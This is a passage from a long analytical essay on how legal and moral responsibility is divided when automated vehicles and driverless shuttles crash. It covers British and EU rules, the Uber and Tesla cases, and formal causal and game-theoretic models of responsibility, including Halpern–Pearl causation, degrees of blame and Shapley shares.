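Some drivers need more than ten seconds to resume control. In a simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds when there was no emergency. A driver who has taken the wheel may also not yet understand the traffic. Regulators could require both a fixed minimum, which a court can easily check, and a manufacturer's own figure, which can allow for a complicated junction. The manufacturer would have to justify its figure even if it meets or exceeds the minimum.

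What the vehicle does if nobody responds is more important. The British Act requires it to keep driving safely while it waits and then to deal safely with the lack of a response. After the waiting period, the user-in-charge loses immunity, except for offences that result from the vehicle failing to handle the situation safely. Someone who ignores a request may therefore have to answer for the car blocking a lane, but not for it swerving into the next one.

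The Act also protects people who take over too late to prevent harm. Suppose the car drives too close to a lorry and then hands back control a second before the lorry brakes. The person is immune if even careful and competent driving from that moment could not have avoided the offence. But the accused must prove that the feature was on and that no waiting period had run out. Few people could do that without the vehicle's records, so a fair handover includes access to them.

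Much of this is still undecided. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation on Britain's safety principles, leaves handover to other parts of the rules. In Germany the issue is less pressing for now, because Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop their Level 3 systems. The parliamentary research service attributes this to high costs and low demand.

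The Department for Transport wants remote assistance not to be safety-critical, and the driving system to keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. That is right for the shuttles. If two operators each watch 25 shuttles and divide their attention equally, each shuttle gets 2.4 seconds of attention a minute. The operator would have a one in 25 chance of looking at the right screen when the child stepped out, and even then could not act in time.

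A duty to prevent collisions would therefore be unfair to the operators, but a duty to answer calls within 30 seconds could be reasonable. The operating company would have to provide enough staff, a live picture and the reason for each call. It should also decide beforehand whether a sick passenger takes priority over a shuttle blocking a junction. The British government has asked what should determine how many vehicles one assistant may support, but it has not yet set a limit.

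### Too much blame or too little

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what can happen when such duties are unfair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

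One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean the valve was closed, and early accounts blamed them for the accident. Porter and colleagues describe a legal counterpart, the "liability sink", in which the nearest operator bears the liability partly because that person is often the easiest to sue.

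An operator in a crumple zone may still have done something wrong, but the objection is to blaming them for more than their share. If a shuttle requested help while the operator was asleep, the operator would deserve some blame, and so would a manager who had rostered them for a 16-hour shift.

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control how it behaves. Nobody can fully predict a machine that learns, so neither its maker nor its operator meets that condition. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

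One reply is that releasing an unpredictable machine is itself a choice. A person who lets a dangerous dog loose is responsible for the bite even without knowing whom it would bite. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that existing ways of demanding reasons and assigning blame are flexible enough to deal with AI. Porter and colleagues also insist that responsibility must lead back to people and institutions, and warn that companies can hide behind a system's complexity.

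These replies work well for the child on the station road. The developer needed only to realise that low sun can blind a camera, not to predict that particular crash. The replies work less well if everyone took reasonable care and the network failed in a way no competent engineer could have expected. Then there may be nobody to blame, as with a rare side effect that careful drug trials could not have found. The child would still need treatment, but the law can provide compensation without finding anyone at fault. The gap in responsibility is therefore real but small, and a company that claims nobody is to blame should have to show what it did to look for the hazard.

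### Two crashes in court

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a Level 4 system, but the prototype relied on a safety driver to watch the road and intervene, much as a driver must at Level 2. The safety driver had been looking at a phone before the crash.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the crew from two people to one. The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors.

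Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Porter and colleagues agree that the driver was negligent but point out that she alone bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures.

A criminal court decides whether each defendant is guilty, not what share of the harm each one caused. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, so no civil jury assessed the company's share.

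A jury did so in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 100 km/h and hit a parked vehicle and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to be watching the road. Tesla argued that he had also overridden its cruise control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

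In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed 33%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

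Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business group that supports Tesla, objects to a duty to include features that aren't standard in the industry. But industry custom is a poor guide for a technology this new, because the first companies to sell it also set the custom.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict against Tesla or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensation. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held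 the driver primarily responsible. The driver's larger share of responsibility does not settle whether punitive damages are justified, because they depend on how badly a defendant behaved, and a company can behave badly while causing less than half of the harm.

In both cases, a human was supposed to be watching the road. The town can't tell from either one how a court would divide responsibility for a shuttle with nobody at the wheel, though the court would have no driver to blame.

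### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive treats software as a product. The child's family could therefore sue the developer over the detector, and the monitor's supplier if the monitor was itself defective. The developer is also liable for defects that arise from its later updates, or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. Under the old directive, a manufacturer could more easily argue that a defect had not existed when the product left the factory.

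The directive also makes an AI system's failure easier to prove. If the family shows that its claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the detector's test results and the recordings of the crash. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that a defect is likely.

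If the detector was defective, the developer would have to pay the child in full, even though the operating company had skipped the cleaning, and then try to recover part of the money from that company. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla owed only its third of the compensation.

A certificate gives a defendant limited help. Courts must consider safety requirements when they decide whether a product is defective, so an approval supported by good evidence can help the developer. But compliance excuses a defect only if the law required the feature that made the product defective. The developer can't rely on this exception, because no rule required it to leave winter mornings out of its tests. Breaking a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption of defect if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Under American law, too, meeting a federal vehicle standard does not exempt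 a manufacturer from liability.

The safety case behind the certificate can help either side. If it shows that the developer tested the camera in low sun and fixed the problems it found, a court may accept that the developer took the hazard seriously. If it contains an unchecked assumption about winter light, the family's lawyer will quote it. Writing less down to avoid this would also look bad in court, and it would leave the developer's own engineers with less to learn from.

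Certifiers can also be liable. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found that the German certification company TÜV Rheinland had been negligent in its work for PIP, a French firm that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP had collapsed years earlier, so the certifier was one of the few parties left that could pay.

### What certification leaves to contracts and courts

| Question | Who settles it |
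|---|---|
| Which organisation must keep the shuttle safe, and is it competent to do so? | The approval or licensing authority |
| Can a person who must intervene do so in time? | The authority in part, though Britain has yet to set detailed rules |
| Who cleans the scanner, and who bears the cost if nobody does? | The developer and the operating company, by contract |
| Who compensates the child? | Insurers and civil courts |
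| Does anyone deserve punishment? | Regulators and criminal courts |
| How much did each failure contribute? | Civil courts, if the case gets that far |

Companies can divide costs between themselves by contract, but under the new directive a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person such as the child. A contract that makes the operating company pay for every crash can weaken safety, because the developer then has less reason to improve the detector. It would be better for each company to pay for the failures it can prevent.

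An authority could ask to see these contracts before it approves the service. It would need to check only that every safety task in the approved file belongs to someone with the staff, money and information to perform it, not decide who should pay. In the example, this check could have revealed that each company expected the other to clean the scanner.

Courts consider the division of responsibility much later, and often not at all, because many claims settle privately. Even a jury's verdict may be hard to apply to other cases. The jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility without having to explain how it reached that number.

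## Calculating responsibility with formal models

Formal models of responsibility calculate such numbers from written assumptions, so anyone who disputes a result can look for the assumption that produced it. The crash with the child is a poor test case because the remote operator never had time to act.

Suppose instead that the developer, after complaints about stops for plastic bags, changes the shuttle so that it brakes hard only if the runtime monitor confirms the pedestrian detector's result. One evening a man collapses on an open stretch of the station road, 150 metres ahead of a shuttle. At 40 km/h the shuttle takes more than 13 seconds to reach him, so the operator has time to stop it. The detector mistakes the man for a bin bag. The monitor has a software fault and would have rejected even a correct detection. The operator does not press the button, and the shuttle hits the man.

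### Writing the crash as equations

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Factors outside the model set the values of some variables, and the equations determine the rest. For this crash, O is 1 if the operator stops the shuttle, D is 1 if the detector works and M is 1 if the monitor works. A is 1 if the shuttle brakes automatically, and C is 1 if it crashes. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the equations are

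A = D ∧ M

C = ¬O ∧ ¬A

That evening O, D and M were all 0, so A was 0 and C was 1.

An analyst can also use the model to work out what would have happened if something had been different. To see the effect of pressing the button, the analyst sets O to 1, leaves everything else alone and solves the equations again. This is called an intervention. Each equation works in one direction only, so setting C to 0 would not make the operator press the button.

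Lawyers commonly ask whether the harm would have happened but for a particular event. The operator's inaction passes this but-for test as a cause, because with O at 1 there is no crash. The detector's failure does not pass, because with D at 1 the monitor still blocks the braking and the shuttle still hits the man. The monitor's failure does not pass either, because each failure was enough on its own to disable the automatic braking. The developer and the monitor's supplier can therefore each blame the other. If the shuttle had no stop button, the test would identify no individual cause.

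### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Testing each failure in an imagined situation where the other component works is an obvious repair, but it also counts some failures that were not causes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. The test correctly counts Suzy's throw as a cause, because the shattering would have depended on it if Billy had not thrown. But it also counts Billy's throw, because the shattering would have depended on his if Suzy had not thrown, even though his rock hit nothing.

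Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, proposed a definition in 2001 that keeps the repair but restricts it. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. In some imagined setting of the other variables, changing the event would have prevented the outcome. If the event stays as it was, the outcome must still happen in that setting, even after the analyst restores any of the variables that link the event to the outcome to their actual values.
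3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a cigarette may cause a forest fire, but dropping a cigarette and sneezing does not count as a cause.

Billy's throw fails the second condition. In the setting where Suzy does not throw, the analyst may restore the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and the bottle then stays whole even though Billy throws. The detector's failure meets the condition. If the monitor had worked, the crash would have depended on the detector, and with the detector still failing, the man would still have been hit.

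*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) made the definition stricter and simpler. An analyst may now hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. Under this version, the detector's failure and the monitor's failure are a cause together, and each is only "part of a cause".

The choice of version of the definition can matter in court. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. A is a but-for cause. Under the older versions, B is a cause if A could have dumped, say, 50 kg, but not if A's only options were 100 kg or nothing. Under the new version, B is not a cause in either case, although Halpern observes that the law would typically treat B as a contributor. Halpern claims to have shown that the new version handles the standard examples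 well, but not to have proved any version right.

### Degrees of responsibility

Under this definition, a party's conduct either is a cause of the outcome or is not. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party. A party whose conduct was not a cause has degree 0.

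If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote decides the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six who voted for the winner has a degree of 1.

| Party | Other changes needed first (k) | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | None | 1 |
| Developer, for the detector | One: the monitor works | 1/2 |
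| Supplier, for the monitor | One: the detector works | 1/2 |

These degrees add up to 2, and in the 6–5 election they add up to 6. They measure how close each party came to deciding the outcome, so nobody could use them directly to divide a bill.

### Shares that add up to one

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation, can also divide responsibility for a crash into shares. The analyst first assigns each group of parties a value, here 1 if the group could have prevented the crash by correcting its own failures and 0 if it could not. The analyst then supposes that the parties correct their failures one at a time, and credits the party whose correction first prevents the crash. A party's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which it gets the credit.

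| Order of corrections | Whose correction prevents the crash |
|---|---|
| Operator, developer, supplier | Operator |
| Operator, supplier, developer | Operator |
| Developer, operator, supplier | Operator |
| Supplier, operator, developer | Operator |
| Developer, supplier, operator | Supplier |
| Supplier, developer, operator | Developer |

The operator's share is therefore 4/6, or 2/3, and the developer and the supplier have 1/6 each. For larger cases there is a formula. With n parties, and v(S) for the value of group S, the share of party i is the sum, over every group S that contains i, of

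(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The developer makes a difference only in the group it forms with the supplier, which gives 1! × 1!/3! = 1/6.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, defend the Shapley value as the only rule for dividing blame that meets three requirements. The shares must add up to the whole group's blame. Renaming the parties must not change their shares. If a party contributes at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, its share must not be smaller in the first. The philosopher David Cooper would reject the first requirement. He compared some group wrongs to a stew, whose flavour nobody can divide among the ingredients.

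That is a reasonable view of blame, but it is little help with compensation, because somebody has to pay. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Ferey and Dehez, who applied Shapley shares to injury cases in which each party's damage depends on what earlier parties did, and found that the shares fitted some existing case law. Where the law makes one company pay the victim in full, as Europe's new product liability rules can, Shapley shares could still help when that company tries to recover money from the others.

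### How the model changes the answer

The degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest set of changes. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) points out that it does not account for how many such sets exist. Shapley shares account for this number, but they are more sensitive to how the analyst draws the model. The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption about the shuttle crash at a time.

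| Assumption | Degrees | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| As above | Operator 1, developer 1/2, supplier 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| A second supplier's monitor could also have confirmed the detection, but failed | Operator 1, the others 1/2 each | Operator 7/12, developer 1/4, each supplier 1/12 |
| The operator would have pressed the button if the detector had raised an alert | Operator 1, developer 1, supplier 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
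| The developer makes both the detector and the monitor | Operator 1, developer 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The second monitor leaves every degree unchanged, but it raises the developer's share because a working detector could now have combined with either monitor.

The alert makes a larger difference. If the operator relies on the detector to know where to look, a working detector would have prevented the crash by alerting the operator, whatever the monitor did. The developer's share of responsibility then triples, and the supplier's falls to zero. An investigator who left this reliance out of the model would assign two-thirds of the responsibility to the operator, whose screen had shown nothing unusual.

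The last row shows a way to game the calculation. A developer that makes both components has a share of 1/2, but if it buys the monitor from another company, the two companies' combined share is only 1/3, even though nothing else about the crash has changed.

### What the party knew

Neither calculation accounts for whether the operator had reason to act. Chockler and Halpern use a second number for this, the degree of blame. It is the party's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations the party considered possible before acting, with each situation weighted by its probability.

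Suppose the operator's display gave a 5% chance that the shuttle needed a stop command to avoid a crash. In that case, failing to press the button has degree 1. In the other 95% there is no crash to be responsible for. The operator's blame is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05

A person's degree of blame can be higher or lower than their degree of responsibility. In a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has a live bullet, and the shooters consider each rifle equally likely to be the loaded one. The person who fired the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

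The degree of blame depends on which state of knowledge the analyst uses. If a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, the doctor's blame is zero based on the doctor's own beliefs, but a lawyer would argue that the doctor should have known. Similarly, if the operator should have opened the full camera picture, and it would have shown a 95% chance that a stop was needed, the blame rises to 0.95. If the analyst uses what everyone knows after the crash, the blame is 1, but this would punish the operator for lacking hindsight. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have treated each of these three states of knowledge as relevant.

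The figure of 0.05 measures how much the operator could expect to change the outcome and leaves out how bad the outcome would be. A court might well consider it reckless to ignore a one-in-twenty chance of running a man over when a needless stop would delay the passengers by perhaps a minute. Friedenberg and Halpern count the burden of acting otherwise only as a reason to reduce blame, so the number could not rise above 0.05. On the other hand, if the same warning appeared a hundred times a day, always obeying it would mean about 95 needless stops.

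Individual blame can also be very small when many people contribute to a harm. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen who share a lake in which all the fish will die if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes that restraint would be pointless, and overfishes too. Each one's blame is close to zero, although together they killed all the fish. Much the same is true of five managers who each expect a launch to go ahead whatever they say.

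Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the blame of the whole group first, allowing for how hard it would have been to coordinate, and then divide it with the Shapley value. In their example of a seven-member committee that wrongly rejects a bill, the group's blame is 0.39. A member who had a lot to lose by changing her vote gets 0.073 of it, and one with the same beliefs but a quarter as much to lose gets 0.120.

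### Who had a strategy to prevent it

Causal models treat a decision as an event like any other. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) contrasts them with models that start from agents and what they can do. In one such approach, a group is responsible for an outcome that occurred if its members could have acted together to prevent it whatever everyone else did, and no smaller group within it could have done so. In the shuttle crash, the operator meets this definition on its own, and the developer and the supplier meet it together.

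Their main example has two self-driving vehicles, one red and one blue, approaching a junction where a pedestrian, Alice, is in the way. The red vehicle can see her, but a building hides her from the blue one. Suppose both drive towards her and the blue one hits her first. A purely event-based calculation gives each vehicle a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The agent-based calculation gives the same result if the red vehicle had warned the blue one. Without a warning, the blue vehicle had no strategy it could have known would prevent the collision, so the two are responsible only as a group. If the red vehicle instead hits her without having warned the blue one, it alone is responsible. These results matter for the companies behind the vehicles because a vehicle cannot be blamed or sued.

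Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, built a formal framework for cases in which agents have incomplete information. Models of this kind usually require a uniform strategy, in which an agent does the same thing whenever it has the same information. Suppose a shuttle is crossing a junction when the operator's picture freezes. Either a man is lying ahead and the shuttle must stop, or a lorry is coming from the side and the shuttle must keep moving. The frozen picture is the same in both situations, so a uniform strategy gives the same command in both, and that command is wrong in one of them. The operator has the power to prevent a crash but no strategy they can knowingly follow to do so. Together, the operator and whoever could tell them about the lorry do have such a strategy.

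The requirement protects the operator less well in the original crash, because stopping every shuttle whenever the picture is unclear is a uniform strategy that would have saved the man. An operator with a blank screen would therefore still count as responsible, unless the model also requires the service to keep running.

### Responsibility in games

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) represents a situation as a tree of successive decisions and records which positions each player cannot tell apart. It defines three kinds of responsibility for a group, each of which requires that the group have no unnecessary members.

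| Kind | What the group could do |
|---|---|
| Forward | Follow a strategy from the start that rules out the bad outcome |
| Strategic backward | At some point in what actually happened, still make sure of preventing it, given what the group knew |
| Causal backward | Have prevented it by acting differently, with everyone else's strategies unchanged |

In one example, three accident victims will each die without help, and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. Beforehand, any three bystanders can save everyone, so each has a 1/4 share of the forward responsibility. If the first and third help and the others do not, the fourth has all the strategic responsibility, because she knew that one victim was left and that she could save that person. The second could still hope that others would step in.

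Now suppose only the first bystander helps, but the fourth would have followed the third one's example. The third could have saved everyone by helping, while the second and fourth could have done so only together. The third bystander's causal share is 2/3, and the second and fourth have 1/6 each, as in the shuttle crash, which has the same structure.

The same shares can also arise from a different structure. In another example, a prisoner dies if one guard loads a gun and a second fires it, or if a third guard shoots. The third guard's forward share is 2/3, but he cannot save the prisoner alone, since one of the other two must also hold back. A reader therefore cannot tell from the 2/3 share whether a party could have prevented the harm alone. Baier and colleagues warn against comparing shares across different models or kinds of responsibility.

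The order of decisions also affects responsibility. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* describes a governor and a board who decide whether a prisoner stays in prison. The paper finds that if the governor has to decide first, he is no longer responsible for the prisoner staying there, because he has no strategy to prevent it.

Baier and colleagues also disagree with the Halpern–Pearl answer on Suzy and Billy. They would hold both equally responsible, and they compare them to two assassins who fire at the same person without knowing about each other. Few people would excuse the one whose bullet arrived second. The example is persuasive about guilt, but an engineer repairing a shuttle needs to know which failure produced the crash, and for that the Halpern–Pearl answer is more useful.

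A responsibility gap occurs when a group could have prevented an outcome but no member could have done so alone. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that, when everyone has full information, a decision process avoids such gaps only if it is an "elected dictatorship", which roughly means that it always ends by handing the decision to one agent. Avoiding every gap therefore conflicts with the principle that a safety-critical system usually should not depend on one person or component.

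### Assigning tasks in advance

The same models can assign duties, or forward responsibility, before anything goes wrong. A group can take on a task if it has a strategy to complete it with the information it will have at the time. Baier and colleagues prove that, if players never forget what they have seen and done, a group has forward responsibility exactly when it contains a strategically responsible group in every course of events that ends badly, and no smaller group does.

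Degrees of responsibility also measure how well a design tolerates faults. Suppose the detector, the monitor and the operator all work, and the shuttle stops for the man. No single failure would have prevented the stop. If the detector or the monitor had failed, the stop would have depended on the operator, and if the operator had failed, it would have depended on both the detector and the monitor. Each of the three therefore has degree 1/2 for the stop. A degree of 1 would have indicated a single point of failure. Yazdanpanah and colleagues propose using degrees in this way to measure resilience, and accept that sharing a task among several agents reduces efficiency somewhat.

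The measure works only if the model includes shared causes of failure. If the operator relies on the detector's alerts, a failed detector disables both ways of stopping the shuttle, and the detector's degree of responsibility rises to 1.

### What the calculations cost

Checking whether a single failure is a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed explanation, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The original definition is harder to apply because the computer must also check what happens when it restores other variables to their actual values. To calculate a degree of responsibility, the computer must find the smallest set of changes. For a degree of blame, it must repeat that search for every situation the party considered possible.

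Baier and colleagues show that, for games, a computer can decide whether a given group is responsible in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree. But the tree can quickly become enormous, as the models used in model checking do. Exact Shapley shares are also hard to calculate because the number of groups doubles with each new party, from 8 for three parties to about a million for twenty. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* that methods of this kind do not scale.

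*Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (2021) restates the known result that if agents have limited information but remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can always decide whether a group has a winning strategy. This result applies to systems that may run forever, not to finite trees like those of Baier and colleagues. Practical tools use shortcuts. For example, *STV* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Knapik, 2019) presents a model checker that searches for strategies under limited information with several algorithms designed to reduce computation.

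More recent work extends the models to design faults and to risk. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) gives Shapley shares to the states of a system instead of to people. If a model checker found that a faulty shuttle could circle the town forever, the shares would show a developer which states contributed most to that run and where a change might help. A pessimistic version assumes that all the other states hinder the correction, while an optimistic one gives shares only to states that the shuttle passed through. The paper uses shares instead of looking for the smallest change because that method can rank a state with a single three-part correction above one with hundreds of four-part corrections.

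In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) combine probability, time, knowledge and strategic power in one logic, and prove that a computer can check its formulas against a model efficiently. The logic could assign responsibility to an operating company that sends out shuttles with dirty scanners for a week, even if by luck nobody is hurt. Most of the other calculations can assign responsibility only after a crash.

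In a case like the shuttle's, the parties would probably need much longer to agree on the two equations than a computer would need to do the calculation. Even a dozen parties form only 4,096 groups, and a laptop can test them all against the equations almost instantly. To agree on the equations, the parties would first have to settle whether the operator would have pressed the button if the detector had raised an alert.

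## Adding responsibility analysis to the certification file

Before the service opens, the operating company could send its operators test alerts at random moments, record how many press the button in time, and put the result in the certification file. The authority could then see whether the operator is a real safeguard before any crash, and investigators would have the measurement as evidence after one.

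### What two research groups have delivered

Yazdanpanah and colleagues argue that calculating responsibility can support both reliability and legality. Developers would make systems more reliable by giving each task only to a person or machine able to perform it. To support legality, investigators would work out who could have avoided breaking a rule after it was broken. The paper sets out a research agenda rather than a tool. It leaves several problems open, including how to assign responsibility when rules conflict, for example when a driverless car carrying a patient must either speed or arrive late at the hospital.

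A project at the University of York, funded by the British government's research agency, promised something closer to a certification document. Its main output was to be a "responsibility assurance case", an argument, supported by evidence, that the allocation of responsibility is sufficient and complete. The project has produced the four senses of responsibility described earlier and a method for reviewing who does what.

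*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method. A team of engineers, lawyers and other experts lists the people, institutions and AI systems involved, their tasks, and what they depend on, such as warnings or training data. The team maps the links between them, then tests each task with guidewords such as "missing", "misassigned", "overloaded", "late" and "conflict", much as in a hazard and operability study.

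In 2024 the researchers still planned to build a safety-case framework around these diagrams. Their later paper, *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (2025), reports positive early feedback from experts but no formal study with safety engineers or trial on a real safety case. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, York's own general framework for AI safety cases, BIG, builds on three other methods.

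No regulator or standards body appears to have adopted either approach. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act assigns duties to companies but prescribes no method for checking that whoever holds a duty can perform it. As a result, a certification file can have at least four gaps.

### Safeguards that nobody can carry out

Suppose the town removes the parking bays on the station road, and the safety case then assumes that nothing parks there. At seven in the evening, a delivery van stops where the bays used to be. Neither the developer nor the operating company has the authority to move it. The town's parking wardens could have it towed, but they finish work at six. A reviewer could easily miss this gap because "no vehicles park on the station road" reads like a fact about the street, when it depends on someone keeping the road clear.

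A formal model would treat each safeguard as a task, and a program would search for the smallest group with a strategy for carrying it out, given what its members will know at the time. Until six o'clock, the operating company and the wardens form such a group, because the shuttles can report the van and the wardens can remove it. After six, when the wardens are off duty, no group can do this, so the town would have to extend the wardens' hours or the shuttles would have to drive in the evening as if a child might be hidden behind the van.

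The model needs to include each party's legal powers, working hours, available information and means of contacting the others. Most of this is in contracts and staff rotas, with little in engineering documents.

The York researchers found a similar gap in a system of their own, which predicts complications in people with diabetes. It was trained on records that clinics keep to treat patients, so nobody had the task of collecting good training data. About 15% of the values were missing for patients from deprived areas, compared with about 5% for others. The team added the task of compensating for the missing data and assigned it to the AI developer, who had the skills to do it. Some bias would remain and would have to be recorded in the safety case.

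### Duties without enough time or information

A file may list the remote operator as a safeguard without showing when the operator would find out about a danger. In the ship collision that Porter and colleagues describe, an operator on shore has a duty to act and sees the danger, but the connection fails before the operator can send a command.

A formal model would add a deadline and a record of what the operator can see. In the case of the man who collapsed 150 metres ahead of the shuttle, the shuttle needs 12.3 metres to stop from 40 km/h, so braking must begin within 12.4 seconds. If the command takes half a second to arrive and the operator needs three seconds to notice the man and press the button, the operator must be looking at the right screen within about nine seconds. An operator who looks at 25 screens in turn, for 2.4 seconds each, will do so only about one time in five.

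An alert would improve those odds, but the detector misclassified the man as a bin bag and raised no alert. The operator is therefore least effective as a safeguard when the detector fails, which is when the operator's intervention matters most.

This calculation needs measured response times, connection delays, the number of screens and the number of false alarms in a normal shift. The operating company can collect all of these in a supervised trial. The company should not tell operators when a drill is coming, because people who expect a test pay closer attention.

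### Harm between systems that passed separately

Two products can each meet their own requirements and still be dangerous together. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two driverless vehicles approaching a snowy junction. If neither brakes, they crash. If they brake, one fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the other with 0.6.

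Even if both vehicles brake, they crash with probability 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. That figure would not appear in either manufacturer's file, because each file describes one vehicle. A certification authority that saw the figure might well exclude snow from both operational design domains.

Mu and Najib also calculate responsibility for a crash in which neither vehicle brakes. They use the Shapley value, but count only the part of the risk that the vehicles could have avoided.

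| Who brakes | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Only the vehicle with the worse grip | 0.6 |
| Only the vehicle with the better grip | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.12 |

The vehicle with the better grip lowers the probability by 0.8 if it brakes first and by 0.48 if it brakes second, an average of 0.64. The other vehicle's average is 0.24. The two averages add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because the remaining 0.12 was unavoidable.

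The more capable vehicle bears more responsibility because it had the better chance of preventing the crash. That is a reasonable explanation of the crash but a poor way to divide the costs, because making a vehicle safer can increase its responsibility. If the maker of the other vehicle fitted better tyres and cut its probability of failing to stop from 0.6 to 0.2, that vehicle's responsibility would double to 0.48.

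The same gap can exist between suppliers. The shuttle's developer might rely on the monitor to catch the detector's mistakes, while the monitor's supplier assumes that the detector rarely makes any. To find such a gap, an analyst needs to know what each company assumes about the other. For separate fleets, the analyst also needs to know how each vehicle behaves when it meets another. Companies may regard some of this information as a trade secret, so the authority might have to hold the joint model itself.

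### Questions an investigation cannot answer

The rules on recorders specify which data to record, but a certification file need not list the questions the data must help answer. For the crash with the collapsed man, those questions include whether a working monitor would have made any difference and whether the operator would have responded to an alert.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues point out that storing every action and message would be inefficient, and that a formal model can identify the minimum to record. In the shuttle's model, the minimum is the detector's output, the monitor's decision, the operator's command and the braking. Investigators also need the software, so they can give the monitor a correct detection and check whether it still fails to brake.

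*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) defines an "accusation" as a different strategy for one party that would have avoided the outcome while everyone else's strategy stayed the same. This definition is useful because it requires an investigator to name what the accused should have done instead. But a strategy includes what people would have done in situations that never arose, and investigators cannot replay a person to find out. The paper acknowledges that knowing everyone's strategy is "a very strong demand", particularly for humans.

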